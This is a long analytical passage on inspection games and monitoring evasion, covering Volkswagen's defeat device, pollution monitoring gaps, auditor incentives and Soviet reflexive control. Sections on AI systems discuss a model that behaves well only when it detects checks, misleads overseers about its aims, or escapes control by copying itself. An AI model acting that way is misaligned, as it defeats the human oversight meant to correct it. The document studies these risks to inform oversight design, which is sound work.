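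Germeier's theory gives a general limit on what the leader can achieve. In Γ₂, the leader can promise one action if the follower complies and threaten the action that hurts the follower most if it does not. This threat can secure any outcome that the follower prefers to the best it could get under punishment. In the inspection example, the harshest punishment is to inspect in every period, and a process that then complies still gets 0. That is also its payoff for complying now, so the threat of more inspections later will not stop it from taking a gain of 1 today.

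The inspector could change this by giving the process something to lose. Suppose the process receives a licence worth 0.1 per period. The inspector announces that after any violation, she will permanently withdraw the licence and inspect every period. She will notice violations from the harm they cause. A violation now gains the process 1 but loses it 0.1 for each further period it would have held the licence. If it expects more than ten further periods on average, it complies without any inspections. If it may be closed down at any time and expects only five more, it violates immediately. The rule therefore works best on a process that expects to operate for a long time, and it gives the inspector a reason not to threaten closure over unrelated matters.

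A penalty can also drive the process away. The economic theory of incentives usually includes a participation constraint, which lets the follower refuse a contract that leaves it too badly off. Groot and colleagues note that this constraint does not appear directly in the games they survey. Under the rule *u* = 2*v*, the factory's cost is 1, compared with 0 without regulation. If moving abroad cost the factory less than 1, it would leave, and the agency would no longer control it.

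If penalties are impossible, the inspector can use rewards instead. Suppose the process loses only its gain when caught, but receives *r* whenever an inspection finds it complying. It complies if *pr* is at least (1 − *p*)*g*, so the threshold is *g*/(*g* + *r*), the same formula with the reward in place of the penalty. But the inspector pays the reward regularly, whereas she never has to impose a penalty that works. With *g* = 1 and *r* = 4, she inspects 20% of the time and pays an average of 0.8 per period in rewards. If a reward costs her exactly what it is worth to the process, her total loss is 1, the same as under constant inspection, whatever the size of the reward. Rewards therefore save money only if the process values them more than they cost her.

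### Penalties and rewards for an AI system

Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency whose staff check an AI agent's work by sampling chats. If they sample one chat in ten at random, and the agent gains 1 by ignoring its instructions in a chat, the penalty must be at least 9 to deter it. The sampling is easy to arrange, but it is much less clear what could serve as a penalty of that size for an AI agent.

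During training, the developers choose the scores, so they can set the system's incentives directly. Suppose that they check a quarter of the training episodes at random and score them as in the inspection table. A violation averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so training pushes the system towards compliance. The system does not need to foresee the penalty, since training can work by selection, as when antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The developers know these payoffs exactly, but they do not know which habit the scores have strengthened. If some feature of an episode reveals whether a check is coming, a system that complies only in checked episodes scores higher than one that always complies.

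After training ends, the system no longer receives scores, and a penalty can deter it only if it expects the penalty and cares about it. Developers can retrain a system, restrict its access to tools, or shut it down, but whether it loses anything as a result depends on its aims. A system that only wants to finish its present task loses nothing if the developers replace it afterwards, so *L* is zero for a violation that they discover after the task is finished. A system with aims that span years could lose a great deal, because retraining might change those aims and a shutdown would stop it from pursuing them.

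A system of this second kind is easier to deter from small violations, but it may have much more to gain from a large one. If it values escaping oversight at 1,000 and loses 4 if caught, the threshold is 99.6%. The formula also assumes that the controller can still impose the penalty after catching the violation, which may not be true if the system can copy itself elsewhere or disable the people who would shut it down. Incentives therefore look more promising for an agent that might cut corners on routine work than for one that might permanently escape control. For the second agent, controllers have to rely mainly on restricting what it can do.

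The threshold can depend on whether copies of an agent share an aim. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 copies and retrains all of them if it catches one. If each copy cares only about its own work, the threshold remains 1/5. But if they share an aim, and retraining each copy sets that aim back by 4, a single violation risks a loss of 4,000 for a gain of 1, and the threshold falls to 1/4,001. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of aim the copies have can't tell whether to check one action in five or one in about 4,000.

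A company could reward the system for passing checks by promising it computing time for a project of its own, or by promising not to change some of its aims. Rewards save money when the company gives up little and the system values what it gets, which might be true of these promises. But the company would have to know that the system wanted the reward, and promising to preserve the system's aims could be dangerous if those aims were harmful.

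The system would also need a reason to believe the company. A firm can check a regulator's budget and sue if the regulator breaks its own rules. An AI system may have no source of information that its developers do not control, and it probably has no court to appeal to. If the developers also test it with invented situations, it has reason to doubt any announcement, including a true one. A public record of promises kept to earlier systems might help, since later systems could learn of it from many sources, but a company would have to start building that record well before it needed it.

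## Regulated firms as strategic controlled processes

Between inspections, a regulator usually knows little about what a firm does beyond what the firm reports, so it is hard to tell whether real firms behave like the strategic process in the inspection example. But in a few cases, someone obtained a second set of measurements that the regulated party did not expect or could not influence. Comparing the two sets gives some of the best evidence on how regulated parties respond to monitoring.

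### The firm in Rasmussen's hierarchy

The hierarchy in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) places companies below regulators and regulators below government, much as Leveson's later diagram does.

Each level also has its own pressures. Competition pushes managers to cut costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Rules always leave some freedom in how to do the work, so these pressures make behaviour drift towards the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen compares the small daily variations in behaviour to the random motion of gas molecules, and one of these variations may eventually cross the boundary. He sees this drift in the court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The drift can happen without anyone intending it, because each decision-maker sees only part of the system.

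A drifting firm doesn't need to think about its regulator. The pressure to cut costs is much the same on the day of an inspection as on the day before, so drift alone would leave a factory's filters equally dirty on both days. A firm that acts strategically will clean them before an inspection it expects. Someone who can compare watched and unwatched days can therefore distinguish drift from strategy.

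Rasmussen writes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He asks whether decision-makers get information about the actual state of affairs and whether they can compare it with their objectives, but not how the sender benefits from what it reports. He also describes a shift in American safety law from detailed rules to general objectives, where companies decide how to meet an objective and then document how they have done so. Under such law, the regulator depends heavily on feedback that the regulated firm has written.

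Rasmussen's general diagram has no arrow for a company that changes the rules. But when he mapped the shipping industry, using investigations of tanker and ferry accidents, he found several. The industry influenced legislators, and shipowners influenced the classification societies, which certify that ships are sound. Shipowners and classification societies also cooperated and did not keep legislators adequately informed. So the hierarchy can represent a firm that influences its controllers, as Leveson's arrow for lobbying also suggests. However, Rasmussen found these arrows by studying past accidents, and he could not have known from the general diagram where to draw them.

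### A car that recognised its test

Diesel cars sold in the United States must meet Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) emissions limits. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. US law prohibits such software, which it calls a defeat device.

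The EPA issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The notice alleged that four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 had the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, so the official test had been misleading for about seven model years. A second notice, on 2 November, covered some 3.0-litre diesels. Later that month, Volkswagen and Audi officials told the agency that the problem affected all of their 3.0-litre diesels, according to the EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015). Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

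By the definition used here, the car was passive. Its software responded to the regulator's action, in this case the test conditions, and would have responded the same way whatever rule the regulator used to decide when to test. The strategic process was the company, which knew how regulators tested cars and designed the engine's behaviour around that knowledge. A model that included only the regulator and the car would show the car's odd behaviour but not the reason for it.

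Surprise tests would not have helped against Volkswagen's software, which could wait until a test had begun before it complied. A lottery works in the inspection example because the process has to choose before it knows whether the inspector is coming. If the process can wait, tests catch no violations, and no rate of testing deters them. To expose the device, a regulator needs a measurement that the car cannot distinguish from ordinary driving. This is difficult because a standard test is always the same, which lets regulators compare cars fairly but also makes the test easy to recognise.

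### A published monitoring calendar

A regulated party that cannot recognise a test in progress can still adapt if it knows the date. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties have to keep airborne particles below national limits. Many monitoring sites measure particles only one day in six, because that costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes each year's dates in advance, so counties can find out which days will be monitored.

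Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate air pollution on the five unmonitored days. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. A NASA satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured how much sunlight was blocked by particles in the air, which gave an estimate of their concentration. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days in the 10-kilometre square around each site.

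Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Few other things follow a six-day cycle, so an innocent explanation is hard to think of. Zou found no gap where nobody had a reason to adapt, which included areas around sites that monitored every day and sites that used the six-day calendar to measure other pollutants that had no legal limit. The gap also disappeared around 490 sites when they closed during the period, having been about 2.1% while they were operating. Zou could make this comparison because the calendar continued and showed on which days the closed sites would have taken readings.

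The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it was much larger when a county had more at stake. It was over 7% if particle levels in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, then the limit for the long-run average, and close to zero if the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap persisted and ground-level pollution changed by the same proportion as the satellite readings, a monitor that sampled only the cleaner days would understate the true average by about 5.5%. A county with a true average of 15.8 would then record 14.9 and pass.

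When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what had been its monitored days and barely changed on the others. This suggests that, while the site was open, someone briefly cut pollution on monitored days rather than moving polluting work to other days.

It is less clear who did this. Factories do not usually see the previous month's readings, and in a county with many polluters they would have to coordinate. Local governments see the readings, and they risk losing federal highway money if the county fails the air-quality standard. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when monitoring was due. He estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties where many people worked in wood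 products, an industry that runs at about 60% of capacity and can presumably pause for a day. Zou did not observe any official asking a factory to pause.

If local governments are responsible, the strategic process is itself a regulator, above the factories and below the EPA. An analyst who looked for evasion only among firms would miss it.

Zou doubts that choosing the days at random, the obvious remedy, would be practical, because staff have to visit the sites to collect filters and then send them to a laboratory. The EPA could draw random dates at the start of each year, but it would need to share them with the local governments, which may be the ones adapting. More frequent monitoring looks more promising. At sites that took readings every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of a response at some of these sites too.

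Continuous monitoring would eliminate the schedule of monitored days, but someone still has to keep the monitors running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped recording when pollution was likely to be high. One in Jersey City took a third fewer readings on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. If a regulator treats missing readings as neutral, the operator has an incentive to omit the bad ones.

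Local officials may also behave differently when a higher authority can observe local conditions directly. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of China's introduction of real-time air pollution monitors, found that local authorities took more action against firms, chose their targets better, and reduced pollution overall.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to its pollution regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own private auditor, who visits three times a year to take readings. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200, which is less than it costs to take the readings.

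In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the plant | the researchers, at random |
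| Who pays | the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | almost nobody | engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of them unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | none | from the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the standard and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

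An auditor who invents a reading could make it as low as he likes, but a reading just under the limit probably attracts less attention than an implausibly low one. The auditors seem to have considered what the regulator would do with the report. An analyst who treats the report only as a noisy measurement would miss this.

Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement was not simply a result of better auditors replacing worse ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the reformed system still placed 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, whereas the colleges found 14% there.

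The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not assigned it at random. They argue the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating some readings would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Auditors knew the 20% rate of repeat visits but not the dates, which is the arrangement that suits an inspector who can commit.

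About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the ordinary one, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of this effect. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

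Although pollution fell, the share of readings that met the standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity less than 10% of the time when the plant exceeded the standard by less than half, but over 70% of the time when it polluted at more than ten times the standard. The plants appear to have responded to the penalties they could expect rather than to the written limit, so honest measurement deters a firm only from violations that the regulator goes on to punish.

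This is strong evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid, but it covers only one state for two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. Something similar may have happened in China, where the authorities assign outside firms to run each city's air monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies cities that still paid their assigned firm by awarding it other contracts. It reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time the city and the firm sign such a contract.

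### Changing the regulator

A firm may find it cheaper to change its regulator than to evade it. Suppose that the inspector has committed to inspecting 25% of the time, which is enough to deter a process that loses 4 when caught. If the process persuades the legislature to reduce the penalty from 4 to 1, the deterrence threshold rises to 50%. A violation now brings the process an average of

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5,

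so it violates every period, and the inspector's loss rises from 0.25 to 7.75. The change is worth only 0.5 per period to the process but costs the inspector 7.5. A law that binds the inspector protects her commitment from her own second thoughts, but it also makes the legislature a more attractive target.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Duflo and colleagues considered whether capture could explain their results. Industry might have persuaded the authorities to set the standard at a level that most plants could just meet. They rejected this explanation because the plants' true emissions, unlike those the auditors reported, did not cluster below the limit. Gujarat's industry did openly try to change the system by asking the High Court to abolish the audits on the ground that the regulator did not act on them, but it lost.

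Boeing's dealings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the 737 Max illustrate less visible forms of influence. The FAA has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it delegates part of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who therefore belong to both the controller and the controlled process. Delegation gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, but it also gives the company some influence over what the FAA learns and how it judges the aircraft.

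In the criminal case, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with defrauding the FAA during certification, FlightGlobal reports. Prosecutors alleged that Boeing had deceived regulators about a flight-control system, according to Fortune (2025). They said the deception affected the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The FAA made that decision using a false process model that Boeing had given it. The agency kept all its formal powers, so a control structure drawn before the deception would look the same as one drawn afterwards.

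These allegations never went to trial. The department charged Boeing in January 2021, and the judge did not approve a later deal that would have required the company to plead guilty, Fortune reports. According to the Department of Justice, the two sides reached a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025, under which Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. The judge, Reed O'Connor, dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 at the government's request, although he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep the public safe. Relatives of people killed in 737 Max crashes appealed, but the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against them on 31 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) explains that the court held they had no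 standing to challenge the deal.

The agreement also lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, although the government could have required an independent monitor. A consultant chosen by the company has some of the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors under the ordinary system. But the consultant does not replace the FAA, and a firm advising a large company under public scrutiny may have more reputation to lose than an auditor who sells reports for $200.

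### Firms, AI systems and AI developers

The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to an AI system that recognises when someone is testing it. But many remedies that work on firms depend on things an AI system lacks. Gujarat's plants responded to better audits because the regulator could close them, and about one in ten had lost its utilities in the year before the experiment. An AI system has no licence or bank account of its own, and its developer would pay any fine for its behaviour.

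A firm's deception also usually involves several people, any of whom may report it out of conscience or in return for leniency. An AI system has no employees who could report it. Volkswagen's device was software that people had written for a purpose, so investigators could look for the code and question its authors. They may be unable to do either if an AI system behaves better in tests because of a tendency it picked up in training.

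But controllers of an AI system have some advantages over a factory inspector. They can copy the system, run the same test thousands of times with one detail changed, and record everything it does. An inspector can't rerun an inspection to see whether the factory's managers would have cleaned the filters without the phone call that warned them.

AI developers are themselves firms, so the evidence about auditors applies more directly to them than to their systems. An audit duty such as the one in Illinois's SB 315 places an auditor between the developer and the state. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who chooses and pays that auditor, and whether anyone independently repeats some of the tests. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick one known to be lenient. It may also control which version of a system the auditor sees, and could supply one that behaves better than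 the version customers use, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner on the test stand. A second auditor could guard against this by repeating some tests through the ordinary public service, using accounts the developer can't identify. That would not work for a system the developer uses only internally, because the auditor would need the developer's permission to access it.

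## Reflexive control, or steering the controller through its beliefs

Volkswagen's software and Gujarat's auditors misled regulators with false measurements. A process can also leave every measurement accurate but mislead its controller about what the process wants, what it can do, or how it would respond to a new policy. An inspector who governs through incentives sets her inspection rate by what she thinks a violation is worth to the process, so a process that can change this belief can change the rate.

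Soviet researchers began to study this kind of influence in the 1960s and called it reflexive control.

### Passing on the grounds for a decision

Reflexive control comes from Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematical psychologist who worked for the Soviet military before emigrating to the United States. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, Timothy Thomas (2004; not Leveson's colleague) quotes his definition, in which one enemy passes to another the reasons or bases for making a decision. The sender keeps its aim secret, and the recipient reasons its own way to the decision the sender wanted.

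Lefebvre compared such situations to a room full of crooked mirrors. *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems* (2017) reproduces the notation he invented for the reflections. The real situation is *T*, and *Tx* is party *x*'s picture of it. Adding another letter gives a second party's picture of that picture. If *c* is the inspector and *p* is the process, *Tc* is the situation as the inspector sees it, and *Tcp* is what the process thinks she sees. To steer her, the process needs *Tcp* and some idea of how she makes decisions based on *Tc*.

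In the Uncle Remus story, Brer Rabbit begs the fox not to throw him into the briar patch, where he is in fact at home. The fox, wanting to hurt him, throws him in. The plea misrepresents what the rabbit wants, and it works only because the rabbit understands that the fox wants to make him suffer, not just eat him.

A simple lie doesn't require this much understanding. A factory manager who says his staff cleaned the filters yesterday, when they didn't, only needs the inspector to believe him. Reflexive control can also work without lies. The military news site SOFREP quotes a 1984 monograph in which Lefebvre wrote that, to predetermine an adversary's decision, "sometimes it is necessary to send him true information". A manager who has laid off the cleaners without telling the inspector might show her a genuine order book with few orders in it, knowing she will conclude that the factory has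 plenty of time for cleaning and needs fewer visits.

If the firm tries to persuade the inspector to visit less often by citing its good record, the inspector can see what it wants and discount the argument. The manager with the order book makes no request, so the inspector isn't alerted to what he wants.

Deterrence changes the consequences of a decision, and the other side has to know about the change. If a firm threatens to sue over every extra visit, the inspector has to weigh a real risk of a lawsuit. The order book adds no such risk and changes only her estimate of what a visit would achieve.

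These categories overlap. An empty threat to sue, for example, is an attempt at deterrence that relies on a false belief about what the firm would do. The theory's literature also defines reflexive control very broadly. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986) quotes a definition that includes provocation, intrigue, disguise and "deceit in general". A narrower definition is more useful for analysing a controller. In this definition, the process starts from the decision it wants the controller to make and works back to the belief that would produce it.

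### Military doctrine and its evidence

Soviet military authors took up the theory in the 1970s. Major General Ionov, one of the first, had to write about "control of the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopedia listed reflexive control. In a 1995 article that Thomas summarises, Ionov sorted the methods into four groups: putting pressure on the enemy, giving false information about the situation, influencing the enemy's decision procedure, and changing how much time the enemy has to decide. The first group includes ultimatums and limited strikes, which are closer to ordinary coercion than to reflexive control as Lefebvre defined it.

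In the same year, Colonel Leonenko described a "filter" of concepts and experience that a commander uses to separate useful information from useless. The main task of reflexive control is to find the filter's weak point. He thought computers might make manipulation easier to detect, because they process data quickly and accurately, but also easier to carry out, because they lack human intuition.

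Captain Chausov considered what happens if the enemy doesn't respond as planned. He measured the risk of an action by comparing the result a commander expects with the worst result any enemy response could produce. In the inspection example, a process that violates because it expects a 6% chance of inspection gains an average of 0.7. If the inspector has seen through its plan and is certain to come, the process loses 4, so the gap is 4.7. A process that complies gets 0 either way.

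Interest has continued since then. *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control* (Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov, 2018), from a Russian air force academy, presents a mathematical model and an algorithm for finding the controlling side's best strategy. A paper from the NATO Defense College uses reflexive control to help explain how Russia seized Crimea in 2014 without open war.

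Evidence that the technique works reliably is much harder to find. The most detailed success Thomas reports is from October 1993, when opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. The security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a fake conversation about storming the building and killing the speaker of parliament. Within minutes, the speaker and another leader came out and told the crowd to capture a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas heard this from a lieutenant in the interior ministry. The timing suggests that the broadcast prompted the two leaders, but nobody knows what they would have done without it.

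In another of his cases, the Soviet Union paraded fake missiles so that Western scientists would waste time trying to copy them. Thomas explains the plan but doesn't name a project that resulted from it. He also reports that some Russians regard the American Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan, as reflexive control that exhausted the Soviet economy. By that standard, almost any expensive mistake by an opponent could count as successful reflexive control, whether or not anyone planned it.

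All of these judgements were made after the event. A fair test would require someone to record the intended decision in advance, count the failures as well as the successes, and compare the results with similar cases in which nobody tried to influence the enemy. Chotikul suggests, in a study she calls preliminary, that the Soviets practised reflexive control intuitively for decades before they had a formal theory of it, which makes it even easier to select favourable cases. Lefebvre also told her that American society as a whole had a "rank of reflection" of zero and Soviet society a rank of one, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure such a rank.

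Chotikul reports a Soviet finding that reflexive control can work without feedback. This would violate one of Ashby's conditions for control, that a controller can find out the state of what it controls. It would also make the problem of evidence worse, because a sender without feedback can't tell whether the message changed anything.

So there is little reason to treat reflexive control as a dependable military technique. But a process could still mislead its controller about its aims, since this requires only that the controller act on her beliefs. The mathematical work examines when such deception would succeed and how long it could last.

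### Beliefs about beliefs

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) credits Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili with turning Lefebvre's largely qualitative idea into rigorous game theory, beginning with a book in 2003. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) sets out the basic model. Agent *i* believes that an uncertain quantity θ has the value θ*ᵢ*, and believes that agent *j* thinks it is θ*ᵢⱼ*. Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs follow, forming an infinite tree. Standard game theory often assumes common knowledge, which makes every entry in the tree the same.

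Let θ be what the process gains from an undetected violation, which is really 1. Suppose it has led the inspector to believe that the gain is 0.25:

| Belief | Value |
|---|---|
| What the process knows about its gain | 1 |
| What the inspector believes the gain is | 0.25 |
| What the inspector thinks the process believes | 0.25 |
| What the process thinks the inspector believes | 0.25 |

The inspector plans for a process that gains 0.25, but that process exists only in her mind. Novikov and colleagues call it a phantom agent. It still affects what happens, because she chooses her inspection rate to suit it.

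In an informational equilibrium, every agent, real or phantom, makes its best choice given its own beliefs, and agents with the same beliefs make the same choice. The definition also requires a finite number of different agents. The idea still applies when an inspector commits first. She picks the lowest inspection rate that would deter the phantom, the phantom complies, and the real process does whatever is best for it at that rate.

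Such an equilibrium is stable if nobody sees anything that contradicts their expectations, even if some of their beliefs are false. Suppose the inspector wrongly thinks that a violation gains the process 5, so she inspects just over 56% of the time. The process complies, as she expected, and she never discovers that inspecting 20% of the time would have been enough. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* calls a stable equilibrium false if it would not be an equilibrium under the true awareness.

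Beliefs about abilities can be wrong in the same way. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) allows a player to be mistaken about which game he is in, like an inspector who doesn't know that the process can conceal violations. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) adds that playing a game can make players aware of something new. An outcome can last only if what the players see doesn't change how they understand the game, so a process with a secret ability may have to leave it unused to keep it secret.

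### Where the regress can stop

The process may consider what the inspector thinks it believes about her, and she may take that reasoning into account. This regress has no logical end, but an analyst has several reasons to stop.

Beliefs often begin to repeat. The misled inspector assumes that everyone agrees on 0.25, so every belief further down her part of the tree is also 0.25. The infinite tree therefore contains only three different agents, namely the real process, the inspector and the phantom. Other cases need more agents. In a puzzle described by Novikov and colleagues, one player knows the sum of two numbers from 1 to 9 and another knows their product. Both say seven times that they don't know the numbers, and in the eighth round the first player names them. A full account of what each could infer from the other's ignorance requires 25 phantom agents.

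A second reason is that deeper reasoning eventually leads back to the same actions. In the inspection example, an inspector who is expected to stay away should expect a violation, and so should inspect. If the other side expects that inspection, it will comply, which makes it safe for the inspector to stay away again. Novikov and Chkhartishvili analyse this kind of limit on the useful depth of reasoning in their 2003 book.

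The cycle also means that an inspector needs to be exactly one step ahead of the process, and she can lose by overestimating how far ahead it is thinking. Suppose the process violates because it expects her to stay away. If she credits it with two further steps, she will expect it to comply, so she will stay away and lose 10. This casts doubt on Thomas's claim, in the military literature, that the side with the higher degree of reflex, meaning the one better able to predict the other's thinking, has the best chance of winning.

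Psychological evidence suggests that people take only a few steps when reasoning about each other's reasoning. In economists' level-k models, a player of rank 0 chooses at random, a player of rank 1 makes the best reply to rank 0, and so on. Researchers who fit these models to real behaviour usually assume that nobody goes beyond rank 2, according to Novikov and colleagues, although some related models include up to seven ranks or have no limit. This is a reason to use only a few ranks when modelling individual people, but it is a weaker reason when modelling a machine or an organisation that can spend months on a decision.

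In the inspection example, commitment is the best reason to stop adding levels of belief. Once the inspector has announced a rate of just over 20% and the process believes her, it complies because complying has the higher expected payoff, whatever it thinks about her reasoning. But commitment doesn't protect the belief she used to calculate the rate. An analyst therefore has to model at least what the inspector believes about the process's payoffs and whether the process knows what she believes.

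### The misled inspector

The deterrence threshold is *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the inspector believes that the gain *g* is 0.25 and the penalty *L* is 4, she gets

0.25/4.25 = 1/17,

or about 5.9%, and decides that inspecting 6% of the time is enough. She expects the process to comply and expects to lose 0.06 per period. But the process really gains 1, so a violation brings it an average of

0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.7,

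and it violates. Her expected loss is

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 10 = 9.46,

almost as much as if she never inspected. Her formula and her arithmetic are correct, and no instrument has given a false reading.

The process could get the same result by exaggerating its fear of the penalty. If the inspector believes that the process loses 16 when caught, instead of 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 16), which is again 1/17. A firm that protests that a fine would ruin it may be exaggerating its fear, as Brer Rabbit did. Thomas also cites a list of reflexive methods that Clifford Reid compiled from Soviet sources. The last method on the list is control over an opponent whose doctrine is game theory. The inspector is such an opponent, so anyone who knows her formula can tell which numbers to misrepresent.

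However, this equilibrium is not stable. She expected compliance, so when the first violation causes harm, she learns that something is wrong. She can then raise the rate to 25%, and the process gains little from the deception unless one violation is enough.

A more patient process could disguise its violations as accidents. Suppose the inspector believes that the process never violates deliberately at a 6% inspection rate but has accidents in 5% of periods. In fact it has no accidents and deliberately violates in a random 5% of periods, so she sees what she expected. Her average loss is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.53, more than twice the 0.2 she would lose if she knew the truth and inspected just over 20% of the time. The process gains only 0.035 per period, but it can continue indefinitely. It has to forgo larger gains now to protect her false belief, which a process that cared only about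 the current period wouldn't do.

The inspector should lower her inspection rate from 20% to 6% only if she is more than about 98.5% sure that the gain is 0.25. If the gain is 0.25, the lower rate saves her 0.14 per period, but if it is 1, the lower rate costs her an extra 9.26. A few months of good behaviour can't make her that sure if a process with either gain would have behaved well.

### Followers that imitate another type

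An inspector who doesn't know the process's payoffs may try to learn them from its behaviour. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if the follower (here, the process) knows that the leader (the inspector) is learning. Gan, Xu and colleagues point out that earlier methods for unknown payoffs assumed the follower behaved truthfully.

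In their main example, an agency protects two conservation areas from a poacher but can patrol only one at a time. Black-market prices change, so the poacher is equally likely to be either of two types. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 but only 1/3 from one on area 2. Type B gains 1 from a successful raid on either area. Both types lose 1 if they raid the area on patrol.

Against a type A poacher who behaves honestly, the agency does best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves him with an average payoff of 0. Against type B, it does best to divide its time equally between the two areas. A type A poacher can therefore gain by responding to patrols as type B would until the agency settles on equal patrols. He then raids area 1 and averages 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The agency's average payoff across the two types falls from 0.25 to 0.

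As a defence, Gan and colleagues propose that the agency commit in advance to a menu specifying how it will patrol against each type it might identify. In this example, the agency makes a tiny change to its patrols against type B, guarding area 1 just over half the time. A real type B then prefers to raid area 2. A type A poacher would have to raid area 2 too to keep up the imitation, which is worse for him than being honest. The agency does slightly worse against type B but recovers nearly all it lost to the deception, averaging 0.2475.

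Gan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal menu is computationally intractable in general, under a standard assumption in computer science, although the problem is easy if followers are honest. It becomes tractable again if the leader can randomise among strategies for each type and uses only menus that make honesty the follower's best choice. They also construct games in which a leader who allows for deception does better than one who ignores it by an arbitrarily large factor. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the follower's choice of what to let the leader learn as an optimisation problem.

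In their model, the follower must keep acting as the type it imitates even after the leader has chosen a strategy. This makes a large difference in the inspection example. If a process with a gain of 1 permanently imitates one with a gain of 0.25, it keeps complying at a 6% inspection rate. The inspector then loses only 0.06 instead of 0.2, so the deception helps her. Gan and colleagues likewise note that follower deception is not always bad for the leader, and give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both sides benefit.

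The process in the misled-inspector case does harm because it drops the imitation once the inspection rate is low. The inspector can limit the damage by committing to a minimum inspection rate rather than a fixed one. A law that requires her to inspect at least 6% of the time keeps her from giving in to the temptation to stay away, but still lets her inspect more if the process violates. If the law fixed the rate at exactly 6%, she would lose 9.46 in every period until the legislature changed it.

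A menu of inspection rates doesn't help her distinguish the two types. The agency could make imitation unattractive because the imitator had to raid the area he liked less. Here, a lower inspection rate never hurts the process, whatever its gain, so every process will claim to be the type that needs the fewest inspections. She needs evidence that the process cannot produce by behaving well for a while.

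### What the control structure would have to record

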